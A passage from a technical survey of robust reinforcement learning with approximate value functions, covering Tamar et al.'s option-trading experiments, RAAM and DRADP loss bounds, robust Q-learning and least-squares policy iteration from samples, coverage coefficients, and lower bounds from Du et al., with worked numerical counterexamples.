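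The 2014 experiments had 100 runs per scenario and were a harder test of the convergence theory. Tamar and colleagues chose γ = 0.98 and an uncertainty set large enough to violate the dominance condition severely, but report no convergence problems in any experiment. For the put option, and for a combination of a put and a call (an option to buy), the robust policy again had a lower chance of a very low payoff than the nominal policy. In a third scenario, the true probability of an upward move depended on the price, but both planners modeled it as constant. The robust policy did better than the nominal one across the whole distribution of payoffs in that scenario.

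These results agree with the two-state example, where the loop also converges well beyond the limits of the condition. But option trading is a favourable case because every path ends by the expiry date. With a separate table for each date, the updates would settle after one pass per date, whatever the opponent did. Radial basis functions that overlap in time lose this guarantee, although the fixed end date, which a controller that has to run indefinitely lacks, probably still helps.

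The experiments measure a low percentile of the reward under the true model, which shows how a policy does when prices move unfavourably. The worst-case value is instead the policy's average reward under the least favourable model in the set. The results are good evidence that robust planning over a fixed basis can produce more cautious policies. But because Tamar and colleagues did not compute the worst-case values of the policies they tested, the results do not show how far the fitted values were from them.

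## State aggregation and what convergence leaves open, 2012–2014

A fitting loop can converge immediately and still produce a policy with very poor worst-case performance. The opponent inside a robust update compares next states by their fitted values. If the basis gives a harmless state and a dangerous one the same value, the opponent gains nothing by making the dangerous one more likely, so the robust update gives the same result as an ordinary one. Two papers from 2012 and 2014 limit the damage from approximation errors by letting the opponent exploit the approximation, though both assume a known model.

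### A crash that the fit averages away

In a problem with two steps and no discounting, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the process. A risky action gives a reward of 2 and leads either to an ordinary state worth 0 or to a crash worth −100. The crash has a probability of 0.01 in the nominal model and at most 0.10 in the uncertainty set. The worst-case value of the risky action is 2 − 0.10 × 100 = −8, so a robust planner that stores a separate value for each state chooses the safe action.

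Suppose the basis has a single feature for both outcomes, so they must share one value. The ordinary state makes up 99% of the data on these outcomes and the crash 1%, so least squares sets the shared value to 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = −1. The expected value of the next state is then −1 whatever the opponent does. The risky action therefore looks worth 2 − 1 = 1, and the greedy policy takes it.

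This equals the risky action's value under the nominal model, so the robust update has had no effect. A larger uncertainty set would not help. If the crash probability could reach 1, the true worst case would be −98, but the estimate would still be 1. More data from the nominal model would only confirm the fitted value of −1.

The basis here is a state aggregation, which divides the states into groups and gives each group one value. Aggregation is an averager, so the loop converges for any uncertainty set, but the basis cannot represent the difference between the two outcomes. In the previous section's divergence example, the basis could represent the true values exactly, but the loop did not converge to them.

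The result also depends on how the fit weights the two outcomes. If the crash made up 10% of the data, the shared value would be −10 and the risky action would get its correct worst-case value of −8. But a designer would have to know which outcome is the bad one before collecting data in those proportions.

### Letting the opponent choose within a group

In *RAAM* (2014), Petrik and Subramanian let the opponent choose the weights. Their four-step algorithm, RAAM (robust approximation for aggregated MDPs), takes a grouping of the states, a set of recorded transitions, a weight for each state and a number ω between 0 and 2.

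1. Treat each group as one state of a smaller problem.
2. For every action and every group member in the data, compute the average reward and how often each group comes next.
3. For each group and action, let the opponent choose a distribution ξ over the group's members. The absolute differences between ξ and the given weights, rescaled to sum to 1 within the group, may add up to at most ω.
4. Solve the resulting small robust MDP, and in each original state take the action that the solution assigns to its group.

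The value of a group *g* therefore satisfies

v(g) = max over a of min over ξ of Σ ξ(s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(g′ | s, a) v(g′) ]

where the first sum runs over the members *s* of the group and the second over the next groups g′. With ω = 0, the opponent has no choice and the method is ordinary aggregation. Two distributions can never differ by more than 2 in total, so with ω = 2 the opponent can put all the weight on the worst member. For values in between, the opponent's best move is to take up to ω/2 of the probability away from the members with the highest values and give it to the member with the lowest. The small problem has one table entry per group, so robust value iteration converges as it does for any table.

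In the crash example, RAAM with ω = 2 assumes that the risky action always leads to the crash, so it values that action at 2 − 100 = −98 and chooses the safe one. Because this estimate does not depend on the crash probability, RAAM would make the same choice even if that probability could reach only 0.012. The risky action would then be worth at least 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is better than the safe action's 0.5.

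A smaller ω can remove this pessimism. If the weights are the nominal shares of 99% and 1%, setting ω = 0.18 lets the opponent raise the share of the crash to 10%, which gives the correct value of −8. Setting ω = 0.004 gives 0.8 for the milder case. The right ω follows directly from the uncertainty set in a problem this small, but it is hard to know in a larger one, where the time spent in each member of a group depends on the policy and on all the transitions that lead there. Petrik and Subramanian recommend uniform weights and ω = 2 as a default, but expect that tuning both will work best in practice.

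### Why the loss bound improves

Let ρ(π) be the true discounted return of a policy, averaged over starting states, and ρ⁻(π) its return in RAAM's small robust problem. Under the true model, the policy divides its discounted time in each group among the group's members. If the opponent used these shares as weights, the small problem would reproduce the true return. With ω = 2, the opponent can choose these shares or any weights that give a lower return, so ρ⁻(π) ≤ ρ(π) for every policy. With a smaller ω, this holds only if the true shares are among the weights the opponent may choose.

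Let π̃ be the policy that RAAM returns and π⋆ the best policy that takes the same action throughout each group. Because π̃ has the highest ρ⁻ of all such policies,

ρ(π⋆) − ρ(π̃) ≤ ρ(π⋆) − ρ⁻(π̃) ≤ ρ(π⋆) − ρ⁻(π⋆)

The only policy on the right-hand side is π⋆, so RAAM may underestimate the values of other policies by any amount without affecting the bound, and it cannot overestimate any of them.

It remains to limit how far RAAM underestimates π⋆. Let ε be the smallest error, over all states, with which one number per group can approximate the values of π⋆. Take the best such approximation and lower it everywhere by ε(1+γ)/(1−γ). The lowered function L satisfies L ≤ T_πL at every state when π is π⋆, which is the test for a lower bound from the first section. It holds for every member of a group, so the opponent cannot push the value of π⋆ in the small problem below L. And L is at most ε +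 ε(1+γ)/(1−γ) = 2ε/(1−γ) below the true values. The loss is therefore at most

2ε/(1−γ)

For ordinary aggregation with fixed weights, the bound is 4γε/(1−γ)², so RAAM improves it by a factor on the order of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the bounds are 200ε for RAAM and 39,600ε for ordinary aggregation. On a scale from −100 to 100, the ordinary bound guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about 0.005, while RAAM's is informative until ε reaches 1. Petrik and Subramanian attribute the larger loss to errors in the values of poor policies, which can make a poor policy look best. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) had earlier addressed the problem through the choice of weights, and found benefits in weighting states by the long-run distribution of a suitable policy.

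On the NIPS conference's review page for *RAAM*, a reviewer objected to the comparison with π⋆. The reviewer's concern was that with a bad grouping, even the best policy with one action per group may be poor, and the bound then means little. Petrik and Subramanian replied that the loss from grouping is separate from the error in the values and that earlier aggregation methods also have this loss.

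### When pessimism picks the worse policy

A smaller bound does not guarantee a better policy. Suppose the first state has two actions, both with zero reward. One leads into a loop of two states whose rewards alternate between 1 and −1, starting with 1. The other leads to a state that gives a reward of −0.9 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, the loop has a value of about 0.5 on entry, and the other state has a value of −90.

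If the two alternating states form one group, RAAM with ω = 2 lets the opponent pick the state with reward −1 at every step. RAAM then values the loop at −100, so it chooses the state worth −90 and loses about 90. Ordinary aggregation with equal weights values the loop at 0 and chooses correctly.

The true values in the loop are about 0.5 and −0.5, so ε is only about 0.5. RAAM's bound is about 100, and the actual loss comes close to it. The system can never spend more than about half its time in the bad state, but the small problem doesn't record which member came before, so the opponent can choose the bad one repeatedly.

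### The pendulum experiment

Petrik and Subramanian tested RAAM on the inverted pendulum, where a controller keeps a pole upright by accelerating the cart beneath it. They used γ = 0.99, a 40 × 40 grid of groups and a 120 × 120 grid of sampled states, which gives about nine states per group. Ordinary aggregation and RAAM both solved the standard problem reliably.

They then added a bonus that only a poor policy could collect, for taking certain actions while the pole was within 0.12 radians of horizontal. A pole that fell past horizontal brought a penalty of 1 per step until the end. As the bonus rose from 0 to 2, RAAM's returns stayed more stable than those of ordinary aggregation. This is probably because a grid cell near the edge mixes states where the pole is about to fall with states where it can stay up a little longer. Averaging over the cell may then make it seem possible to remain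 there and keep collecting the bonus.

Robust aggregation added little computation. One update of all 1,600 groups took 8.7 milliseconds with ordinary aggregation, 8.8 with ω = 2 and 9.7 with ω = 1. But the robust runs in the plotted comparison used ω = 0.5 and ω = 1.5, while the main theorem is for ω = 2. Another NIPS reviewer asked for tests with larger aggregation errors as well as changed rewards. The experiment supports the claim that RAAM is less likely to choose poor policies that look good, but only on one problem with a fairly fine grid.

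### Minimising the bound directly

RAAM is a special case of a more general method from two years earlier. The idea behind that method appears in the slides of Petrik's thesis defence, *Optimization-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2010). Researchers had usually taken an algorithm for small problems, added an approximation and then looked for a bound on the result. Petrik proposed starting with a bound and designing an algorithm to minimise it. He pointed out that the bounds for approximate policy iteration can be larger than the values themselves.

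*Robust Value Function Approximation Using Bilinear Programming* (Petrik and Zilberstein, 2009) had already applied this idea to the Bellman residual, the largest change that one more exact update would make to a function. *Approximate Dynamic Programming By Minimizing Distributionally Robust Bounds* (Petrik, 2012) applied it to the policy's loss. Its method, distributionally robust approximate dynamic programming (DRADP), works with any linear basis that includes a constant.

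DRADP uses the share of discounted time, u(s, a), that a policy spends in state *s* taking action *a*. The policy's return is Σ u(s, a) r(s, a)/(1−γ). The true shares satisfy one balance equation per state, which says that the share of time spent in the state equals 1−γ times the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states.

With ten trillion states there are ten trillion such equations. For each feature, DRADP multiplies the equations by the feature's values and adds them up, which leaves one equation per feature, or 66 for the quadratic basis of the first section. Many divisions of time besides the true one satisfy these 66 equations. The opponent picks the one with the lowest reward from all that do, but can use only the policy's own actions. Because the true division is among the candidates, the result is a lower bound on the policy's return. DRADP chooses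 the policy with the highest lower bound. If the features mark the groups of an aggregation, this is RAAM with ω = 2.

Let η be the smallest Bellman residual of any representable function. Petrik proves that the loss, averaged over starting states, is at most

2η/(1−γ)

The proof resembles the one for RAAM. Let *v* be a representable function with residual η, and let π be its greedy policy. The optimal values are at most η/(1−γ) above *v*. If we lower *v* by the same amount, it satisfies v ≤ T_πv at every state, so DRADP's lower bound for π is at least as high as the lowered *v*. That bound is therefore at most 2η/(1−γ) below the optimal values.

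This bound measures loss against the best of all policies, not just the best one that respects a grouping. If the basis can approximate the optimal values to within ε, then η is at most (1+γ)ε. At γ = 0.99, the loss is then at most about 400ε, twice the RAAM bound. The bound for approximate policy iteration is 19,800 times the largest error in any round, and that error may be much larger than ε.

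Petrik also states a bound without the factor 1/(1−γ). It says that the loss is at most the smallest average gap, over starting states, between the optimal values and a representable function that never exceeds them. The example with the two loops contradicts this. A function with one value per group can match the optimal value of the first state and stay at or below the optimal values elsewhere, so the stated bound is zero, but DRADP's loss is about 90. The proof assumes that every function below the optimal values passes the test v ≤ T_πv for the optimal policy, when only the converse is true.

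Another bound uses a weighted average of the residuals instead of the largest one. It requires a number C and a fixed distribution μ such that the probability of moving to any state s′ is never above Cμ(s′), and it grows in proportion to C. Petrik notes that C must be known in advance because it cannot be determined from samples. If actions are deterministic and every state is the outcome of some action, C is at least the number of states, which cancels practically all the benefit of averaging. RAAM uses the same coefficient in some of its bounds, and one of its reviewers could not think of many MDPs that would satisfy the condition, and certainly not large ones.

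### The cost of the optimisation

For a fixed policy, a linear program gives the lower bound, and standard software solves it efficiently. Choosing the policy at the same time is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming*, a longer treatment of Petrik and Zilberstein's method, states that this kind of optimisation may take exponential time, and that this is unavoidable because minimising the error bound is NP-hard. RAAM avoids the difficulty because its opponent chooses separately for each group and action, so ordinary robust value iteration is enough.

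Petrik rewrote the DRADP problem as a mixed-integer linear program, with one binary variable for each sampled state and action. The program's size depends on the number of samples and features, not on the number of states. He argued that solving a hard problem with a definite solution is still better than using least-squares policy iteration, a popular method that may never converge.

In his experiments, he limited every method to 60 seconds. On the inverted pendulum, with nine radial basis functions and a constant, DRADP needed few samples to balance the pole for much longer than least-squares policy iteration. The results are averages over only five runs, each capped at 3,000 steps.

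The second test used a chain of 30 states with ten polynomial features and 1,000 randomly chosen starting distributions. State 20 gave a reward of 10. State 3 gave a reward of 4 but lay between two states that each carried a penalty of 50, a pattern that is hard to fit with smooth polynomials. DRADP again did significantly better than the other methods.

### From approximation error to an uncertain model

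In both papers, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Petrik and Subramanian wrote in their reply to the reviewers that Tamar and colleagues approximate the solution of a robust MDP, whereas RAAM uses a robust MDP to get a better approximation. RAAM estimates a single next-state distribution from samples for each action in each original state, so its lower bound on the return holds only for the model that generated those samples.

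RAAM protected against the crash only because the two outcomes shared a group. If we improve the basis by giving each outcome its own group, the approximation error disappears and the opponent has nothing left to choose. RAAM then assigns the risky action a value of 2 − 1 = 1 and selects it, although the worst case is still −8.

To cover both kinds of error, the opponent has to choose a member of the group and a transition distribution from that member's uncertainty set. The risky action is then worth −8 with separate groups and −98 with a shared one. Neither paper analyses this version, but the argument for RAAM's bound carries over if the uncertainty set is rectangular. The argument requires only that the update preserves order and that lowering a function by a constant *c* lowers its update by γc, and the robust update has both properties. The bound of 2ε/(1−γ) then applies to worst-case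 returns, with ε measured against the worst-case values of the best policy with one action per group.

The DRADP bound carries over in the same way. The task is to find a policy π and a representable function L that maximize L's average over starting states, subject to L ≤ T_πL at every state under the robust update. That policy's worst-case loss is at most 2η/(1−γ), where η is now the smallest robust residual of any representable function. This gives a worst-case bound for a fixed basis without the transition-dominance condition. The bound does not apply to the projected robust method, because its least-squares fit need not satisfy the inequality. In the crash example, the shared value of −1 violates the inequality at the crash state, which is worth −100.

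These bounds can still be too large to use. If any group contains two states whose worst-case values differ by 2, then ε is at least 1, and at γ = 0.99 the bound guarantees nothing. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim and Autef, 2019) extended the aggregation result to kernel averagers. Values fitted with kernel averagers can vary gradually where aggregated values have to jump between groups, so ε may be smaller, but the result still does not cover the quadratic basis.

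Sampling weakens the guarantees further. The opponent in RAAM can choose only among group members that appear in the data. If a grid cell has nine samples and none of them is the cell's dangerous state, the opponent cannot choose that state, and the computed return may be higher than the true one. Petrik and Subramanian treat finite-sample bounds as outside the scope of their paper, and Petrik adds the sampling error to his bounds as a separate term without analysing its size.

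## Learning the robust fit from samples, 2017–2021

Many simulators don't reveal their transition probabilities and return only one randomly drawn next state for each state and action submitted. These samples are enough to estimate an average, but the opponent's choice depends on the probabilities themselves. Tamar and colleagues estimated the averages from recorded trajectories and took the uncertainty set at each state as given. Three later papers study uncertainty sets centred on a nominal model that the learner can only sample. Their guarantees concern different quantities, and none of them bounds the policy's loss at every state when the value function is fitted.

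### A sample plus a correction

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, write each distribution in the set as p + u. Here *p* is the unknown nominal distribution and *u* is a shift from a set U, with entries that sum to zero. The worst-case expected value of the next state then splits into two parts:

min over u of Σ (p(s′) + u(s′)) V(s′) = Σ p(s′)V(s′) + min over u of Σ u(s′)V(s′)

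A single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the first part, and the second part can be computed without *p* if U is known. Their robust Q-learning keeps a table with one entry per state and action. After each observed transition from *s* to *s*′ under action *a*, it updates the table as follows:

1. Take the largest entry at each state *x* as the value V(x).
2. Find the shift *u* in U that makes Σ u(x)V(x) as low as possible.
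3. Move the entry Q(s, a) a small step towards r(s, a) + γV(s′) + γ Σ u(x)V(x).

(Roy and colleagues minimise costs instead of maximizing rewards, which only reverses the signs.)

U is not fully known, because a shift must keep every probability between 0 and 1, and checking this requires knowing *p*. Roy and colleagues therefore drop the requirement and let the opponent choose from a larger set Û, such as a full ball or ellipsoid of shifts. These shifts can produce points outside the probability simplex, the set of valid distributions.

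For example, suppose an action always leads to an ordinary state worth 0 and never to a jackpot state worth 100. If Û allows shifts of up to 0.1, the opponent can assign "probabilities" of −0.1 to the jackpot and 1.1 to the ordinary state. The expected value is then −10, although neither state is worth less than 0.

### What the bound for a table allows

The mismatch between the two sets, κ, is the largest distance from a shift in Û to the nearest shift in U, where distance is the sum of absolute differences. In the jackpot example, κ is 0.2.

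The mismatch weakens the contraction. The proof for exact robust planning relies on the fact that an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. With weights of −0.1 and 1.1, whose absolute values add up to 1.2, the result can exceed the largest gap by 20%. In general the excess is at most a factor of 1 + κ, so the update is still a contraction if γ(1 + κ) < 1. Under this condition, Roy and colleagues prove that the table converges with probability one, and that its largest error is at most

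γκ / (1 − γ(1 + κ))

times the largest absolute value in the table of optimal robust values. (In their notation, with ϑ for the discount factor and β for the mismatch, this is ϑβ/(1−ϑ(1+β)).)

| Mismatch κ | Permitted error, γ = 0.9 | Permitted error, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.09% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 0.005 | 4.7% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 9.9% | 9,900% |

A table of zeros has an error of 100% by this measure. At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.005, the theorem therefore guarantees hardly more than a user would get without learning anything.

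The theorem compares the learned table with the optimal robust values, but a user cares about the worst-case return of the resulting policy. Bounding the policy's loss usually means multiplying the table's error by 2/(1−γ), as in the classic greedy-policy bound. Here that factor is unnecessary, although Roy and colleagues do not point this out. The substitute set contains the true one, so applying the exact robust update for the greedy policy to the converged values V′ does not lower any of them. By Iyengar's test, V′ is then a lower bound on that policy's worst-case value, and the loss is at most the table's error. If the largest true value is 100, a mismatch of 0.005 permits a loss of 98.

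The size of κ depends on the problem. Roy and colleagues note that it is zero if every nominal distribution is far from the edge of the simplex compared with the size of the set. But in most large problems an action can lead to only a few of the states, so nearly all its transition probabilities are zero and the distribution lies on the edge. A ball of radius *r* over *n* states includes a shift that raises half of the probabilities by r/√n and lowers the other half by the same amount. Almost none of the lowering is possible, because most of the probabilities are already zero, and κ is about r√n. With 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, the theorem then applies only if *r* is below about 0.0001. Such a ball lets the opponent move less than one ten-thousandth of the probability from one state to another. A designer who knows which next states are possible can confine the shifts to those states, but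 the method was meant to work without such knowledge.

Roy and colleagues tested their tabular algorithms on small control tasks and games from OpenAI Gym. They perturbed the models by adding a small probability of moving to a random state after each action. In line with the theory, they report that the robust versions did better than the standard ones while the substitute set stayed inside the simplex, and got worse once it extended outside. They chose the set's size by cross-validation, which tunes for performance and does not ensure that the set contains the true model. Scores varied somewhat erratically with the set's size, which they attribute to a small sample.

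### The linear version

For larger problems, Roy and colleagues fit a weighted sum of features, using the same projection as Tamar and colleagues and the same transition-dominance condition with constant β. They also redefine the mismatch. It is now the largest weighted-norm distance between a shift in Û and the nearest one in U, divided by the smallest share of time that the data spend in any state. With κ for this new quantity, their theorem requires

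β² + γ²κ² < ½

and the combined update and projection then contract by a factor of q = √(2(β² + γ²κ²)). They bound the error of the fitted function Ṽ by

‖Ṽ − V^π‖_d ≤ ( γκ‖V^π‖_d + ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖_d ) / (1 − q)

This bound limits only the weighted error in the value of one fixed policy. The first term in the numerator is the error from using the substitute set, and the second is the smallest error the basis allows.

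The condition excludes most practical discount factors. Transition dominance forces β to be at least γ, so γ must be below √½, or about 0.71. At that discount factor, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 3% as much as an immediate one. Roy and colleagues also state a result for κ = 0 that needs only β < 1, but Tamar and colleagues had already proved it. The limit of 0.71 comes from the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) in the proof. Applying the triangle inequality to the weighted norm at that step instead changes the requirement to β + γκ < 1, which some positive κ satisfies for any γ below 1.

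But κ would have to be tiny, and dividing by the smallest visiting share makes it large. Suppose the data are spread evenly over 10,000 states, and a shift in Û differs from the nearest valid shift by 0.1 at each of two states. The weighted norm of the difference is only about 0.0014, but dividing it by the smallest share, 1/10,000, gives κ ≈ 14.

### Robust least-squares policy iteration

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) uses the same split into a nominal part and a shift, and again replaces U with a substitute set. It adds multi-step updates and bounds the policy as well as the fitted values.

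A multi-step update adds up the rewards over several transitions before using the fitted value. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the longer stretches get. In an exact robust version, the opponent would respond at each step to a different intermediate value function, which is very hard to estimate from samples. Panaganti and Kalathil instead let the opponent respond to the current fitted function at every step. This approximation does not change the answer in the exact case. Once the values are right, all the intermediate functions equal V^π, so V^π is still a fixed point.

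The algorithm alternates between two stages.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator. After each transition, update running averages of the features, the rewards and the opponent's correction, and use them to adjust the weights until they settle.
2. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state.

Because each policy gets its own data, the dominance condition has to cover only the difference between models, not between policies. But switching policies requires values for every action in a state. If a policy always takes the same action there, it produces no data about the other actions, so their fitted values are extrapolations.

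With κ for the distance between the two sets, the error bound for a fixed policy is

‖V^π − Ṽ‖_d ≤ ( ‖V^π − ΠV^π‖_d + βκ‖V^π‖_d / (1 − βλ) ) / (1 − c)

where c = (β(2 − λ) + κγ) / (1 − βλ)

One term of the bound is the smallest error the basis allows, and the other comes from the substitute set, as in the bound of Roy and colleagues. The constant *c* limits how much of an error remains after one update. The theorem requires that c < 1 and that the data visit every state in the long run. Under these conditions, the weights converge to a unique solution with probability one.

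Multiplying out c < 1 cancels λ and gives 2β + κγ < 1. Since β is at least γ, the theorem applies only to discount factors below ½. A reward ten steps ahead then counts for less than a tenth of a percent as much as an immediate one. As in the linear theorem of Roy and colleagues, part of this restriction comes from the proof. The constant has a 2 where one would expect a 1, as happens when a proof bounds the nominal average and the opponent's shift separately. With λ = 0 and a known set, the update is the ordinary robust one. The argument of Tamar and colleagues then shows that it contracts by a factor of β, so any β below 1 suffices.

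For the policy, Panaganti and Kalathil assume that κ = 0 and that the basis can represent the worst-case values of every policy with a weighted error below δ. Two further constants, C₁ and C₂, compare visits under the nominal model. Roughly, the long-run visits of every policy must be at least 1/(C₁C₂) of those generated by starting from a chosen distribution μ. In the long run, the policies then satisfy

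‖V⋆ − V^π‖_μ ≤ 2√(C₁C₂) · c · δ / (1 − c)³

This bounds the root-mean-square average of a policy's worst-case loss over μ. Concentrating μ on a single starting state gives a bound for that state. However, C₁C₂ must then be large enough to cover states that the policies reach from there but rarely visit in the long run.

Even where the theorem applies, its bounds are large. With γ = 0.4, β = 0.45 and λ = 0, c is 0.9, and the bound on the fitted values is ten times the best error the basis allows. The argument of Tamar and colleagues gives a factor of 1.8. The bound on the policy is 1,800δ in the best case, where C₁C₂ = 1. With rewards between −1 and 1, values at this discount factor span a range of only 3.3, so the policy bound guarantees nothing once δ exceeds about 0.002.

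Panaganti and Kalathil trained their algorithm on two Gym tasks with the standard settings, then tested it with changed physics. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, they changed the force of each push by up to 80%. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, they changed the engine power by up to 50%. They compared its average total reward with that of ordinary least-squares policy iteration and several other methods, including deep-learning methods designed to be somewhat robust.

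The tests do not check the theorem. Both simulators are deterministic, so a stronger push leads to a next state that has zero probability under the nominal model. That violates the dominance condition at any positive discount factor. Average reward at selected settings also does not establish the lowest value over an uncertainty set, which may occur at an untested setting.

### Minimising a loss instead

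Roy and colleagues also proposed a method that does not need the dominance condition. Instead of repeating the projected update, it measures how far the fitted function is from satisfying the projected robust equation,

J(w) = ‖Ṽ − ΠT_πṼ‖_d²

and adjusts the weights to reduce J. They call J the mean squared robust projected Bellman error. Its ordinary counterpart had already produced stable algorithms for data that do not come from the policy under evaluation. A second set of weights, which adapts faster, estimates a part of the gradient that a single sample cannot provide. For this method they assume that the true and substitute sets coincide and that all states share the same set of shifts.

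Their theorem states that the weights converge to a stable equilibrium of gradient descent on J, which they describe as a local minimum. The proof requires the opponent's best response to vary smoothly with the weights. For a linear basis, however, the inequality they use to guarantee this would make the response the same at every weight. In the two-state divergence example from the second section, the response switches abruptly where the weight changes sign.

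Wang and Zou avoid some of these problems by using the mixture set from the first section, also called R-contamination, for which the opponent's problem has an explicit solution:

worst-case expected value = (1 − R) · E_p[V] + R · min V

The opponent puts its whole share R on the state with the lowest value. Every member of the set is a valid distribution, so the method needs no substitute set and no κ. One sampled next state again estimates the average, and for a table the update is a contraction at every discount factor below 1. For a linear basis, Wang and Zou minimise a version of J in which a smooth function replaces the minimum over states. They prove a rate at which the gradient approaches zero. This guarantees that the weights reach a stationary point, where the loss is flat to first order, but it does not bound how far the fitted values are from V^π.

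The two-state example with fitted values *w* and 2*w* shows how large that distance can be. In that example, repeated fitting diverged when it started from a negative weight with γ = 0.99 and e = 0.25. Wang and Zou's set with R = 0.5 gives the opponent the same power. With all rewards zero, gradient descent on J converges to the correct answer, *w* = 0, so the new method prevents this divergence.

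If the reward is instead −1 at every step, the projected equation has no solution, but J still has a minimum. For negative weights, one update and projection turn *w* into 1.0395w − 0.6, so the old and new weights differ by 0.6 − 0.0395w. For positive weights they also differ by at least 0.6. J therefore has its global minimum at w = 0, where it equals 0.9. Gradient descent reaches this point, which gives an estimated value of 0 in both states, although the true value is −100. A better optimiser would not help, because the loss has no lower point. Smoothing the opponent's choice only rounds off the corner at w = 0 and leaves a stationary point nearby.

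A loss of zero doesn't prove that the fit is accurate either. With a reward of +1, J is zero at both solutions of the projected equation. One solution gives fitted values of about 5.5 and 11, and the other gives about −15.2 and −30.4, while the true value is 100 in both states. Gradient descent finds one or the other depending on the sign of the starting weight.

### Why an average error does not bound the worst case

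When the theorems for linear fits bound an error, they bound only its weighted average across states. As with the fit of Tamar and colleagues, the error at a single state s can be as large as the weighted error divided by √d(s), where d(s) is the state's visit weight. A weighted error of 0.1 therefore allows an error of 0.1/0.001 = 100 at a state with a visit weight of one in a million. If the fit were exact everywhere else, it could value that state at 0 when its true worst-case value is −100, and the weighted error would still be 0.1.

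This would hardly affect the average return under the nominal model, because an error of 100 that occurs once in a million steps adds 0.0001 to the average error. But the opponent can choose a model that makes the state more frequent. If an action leads to the state with probability 0.1 under some model in the set, the estimated worst-case value of that action can be too high by almost 10. A greedy policy may then choose the action because of this error, and so reach the state more often than the policy that produced the data.

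How much more often the opponent can reach a state depends on the uncertainty set. Suppose a robot fails only after six slips in a row, and each step has a slip probability of 0.1 in the nominal model. It is then in the failure state one millionth of the time. If the set allows a slip probability of 0.19, that share can rise to 0.19⁶, or about 47 millionths, because each slip is 1.9 times as likely and the factors multiply over the six steps. The mixture set with R = 0.1 is far less restrictive. It lets the opponent send the robot straight to the failure state with probability 0.1 at every step, which is 100,000 times the nominal share.

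### Coverage over the whole set

For a policy π and a model P in the uncertainty set, let ν(s) be the share of discounted time that π spends in state *s* under P, and let d(s) be the share of the data drawn from *s*. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio ν(s)/d(s) over all states, all models in the set and all policies that the method might return. C is infinite if the data contain no samples from a state that one of these policies can reach under one of these models.

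Since ν(s) is at most C·d(s) everywhere, replacing *d* by ν in the average of squared errors multiplies it by at most C. The root-mean-square error under the worst-case model is therefore at most √C times the weighted error. In the robot example, with a weighted error of 0.1, the six-slip route gives a factor of √47 ≈ 7 for the failure state and a bound of about 0.7. The mixture set gives a factor of √100,000 ≈ 316 and a bound of about 32.

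Transition dominance is a strict form of coverage because it limits every transition, while coverage in general allows a transition to become much more likely as long as the states it leads to are common enough in the data. Under transition dominance, the probability of any sequence of *t* transitions, discounted by γ^t, is at most β^t times its probability in the data. If the process starts from the data distribution and the data come from the policy under evaluation, adding up these limits gives C ≤ (1−γ)/(1−β), which is 2 for γ = 0.99 and β = 0.995. Later offline methods, which learn from a fixed data set, assume some form of coverage.

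Such an assumption is hard to verify. Samples come only from the nominal model, which Panaganti and Kalathil list among the main challenges, and ν belongs to models that the learner cannot run. Even *d* is hard to measure where it matters most. If a state does not appear in *n* independent samples, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its visit weight is below about 3/*n*. A 95% chance of visiting a state with a weight of one in a million requires about three million independent samples, and samples along a trajectory are not independent.

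If the models in the set were known exactly, one could compute the largest possible ν(s) for a given state by solving another planning problem. The reward is 1−γ in that state and zero elsewhere, and both the policy and the model are chosen to maximize the expected discounted return. But every state needs its own planning problem, each with as many states as the original. Fitting the value functions of these problems over a basis would introduce the kind of error that coverage was supposed to control.

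The opponent that the algorithm computes during training is not a reliable guide either, because its model is chosen using the fitted values. In the earlier crash example, the opponent gained nothing by making the crash more likely, so visits simulated under its choice would have shown nothing unusual. A designer with an adjustable simulator can still run the policy under a range of deliberately chosen models and compare the visits with the training data. The largest ratio found this way is a lower bound on C, but the error bound requires an upper bound.

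## Hardness results and models built to suit the basis, 2020–2026

An ordinary MDP is a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains a single model, so a learning method that bounded the worst-case loss for every robust MDP and every basis would also bound the loss for every ordinary MDP. Two lower bounds rule out such a guarantee for methods that learn from a feasible number of samples, even when the basis fits well or the data have good coverage. Much of the later robust literature instead restricts the transition models and uncertainty sets so that applying the robust update to a function the basis can represent gives another function it can represent.

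### Good features that give no hint

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2020) hide a reward in a tree of choices. If a learner makes 30 left-or-right choices in a row, for example, the tree has 2³⁰ final states, about a billion, one for each possible sequence. One final state gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.

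Each choice gets a random feature vector of length 1 with 8,300 entries. A billion such vectors can all be nearly perpendicular, with the inner product of any two between −0.1 and 0.1. If the weights at some step equal the feature vector of the correct choice, the fitted value is 1 for that choice and within 0.1 of zero for every other. The basis therefore contains a function within 0.1 of the true action values, and the greedy policy for that function reaches the reward.

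The learner does not know which weights these are. Each episode tests one final state, and a result of zero rules out only that state, because the random features don't indicate where the reward is. To find the reward with 90% probability, the learner has to try 90% of the final states, which takes nearly a billion episodes. Knowing the tree's structure would not help, since only the reward is hidden.

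Du and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps H unless the error of the basis is below roughly √(H/k), where k is the number of features. Their proof uses a tree of states whose feature vectors are nearly orthogonal, and the error limits how much any two vectors can overlap. If the error had to be 0.01 instead of 0.1, 8,300 dimensions would have room for fewer than 50,000 such vectors, far too few for the tree.

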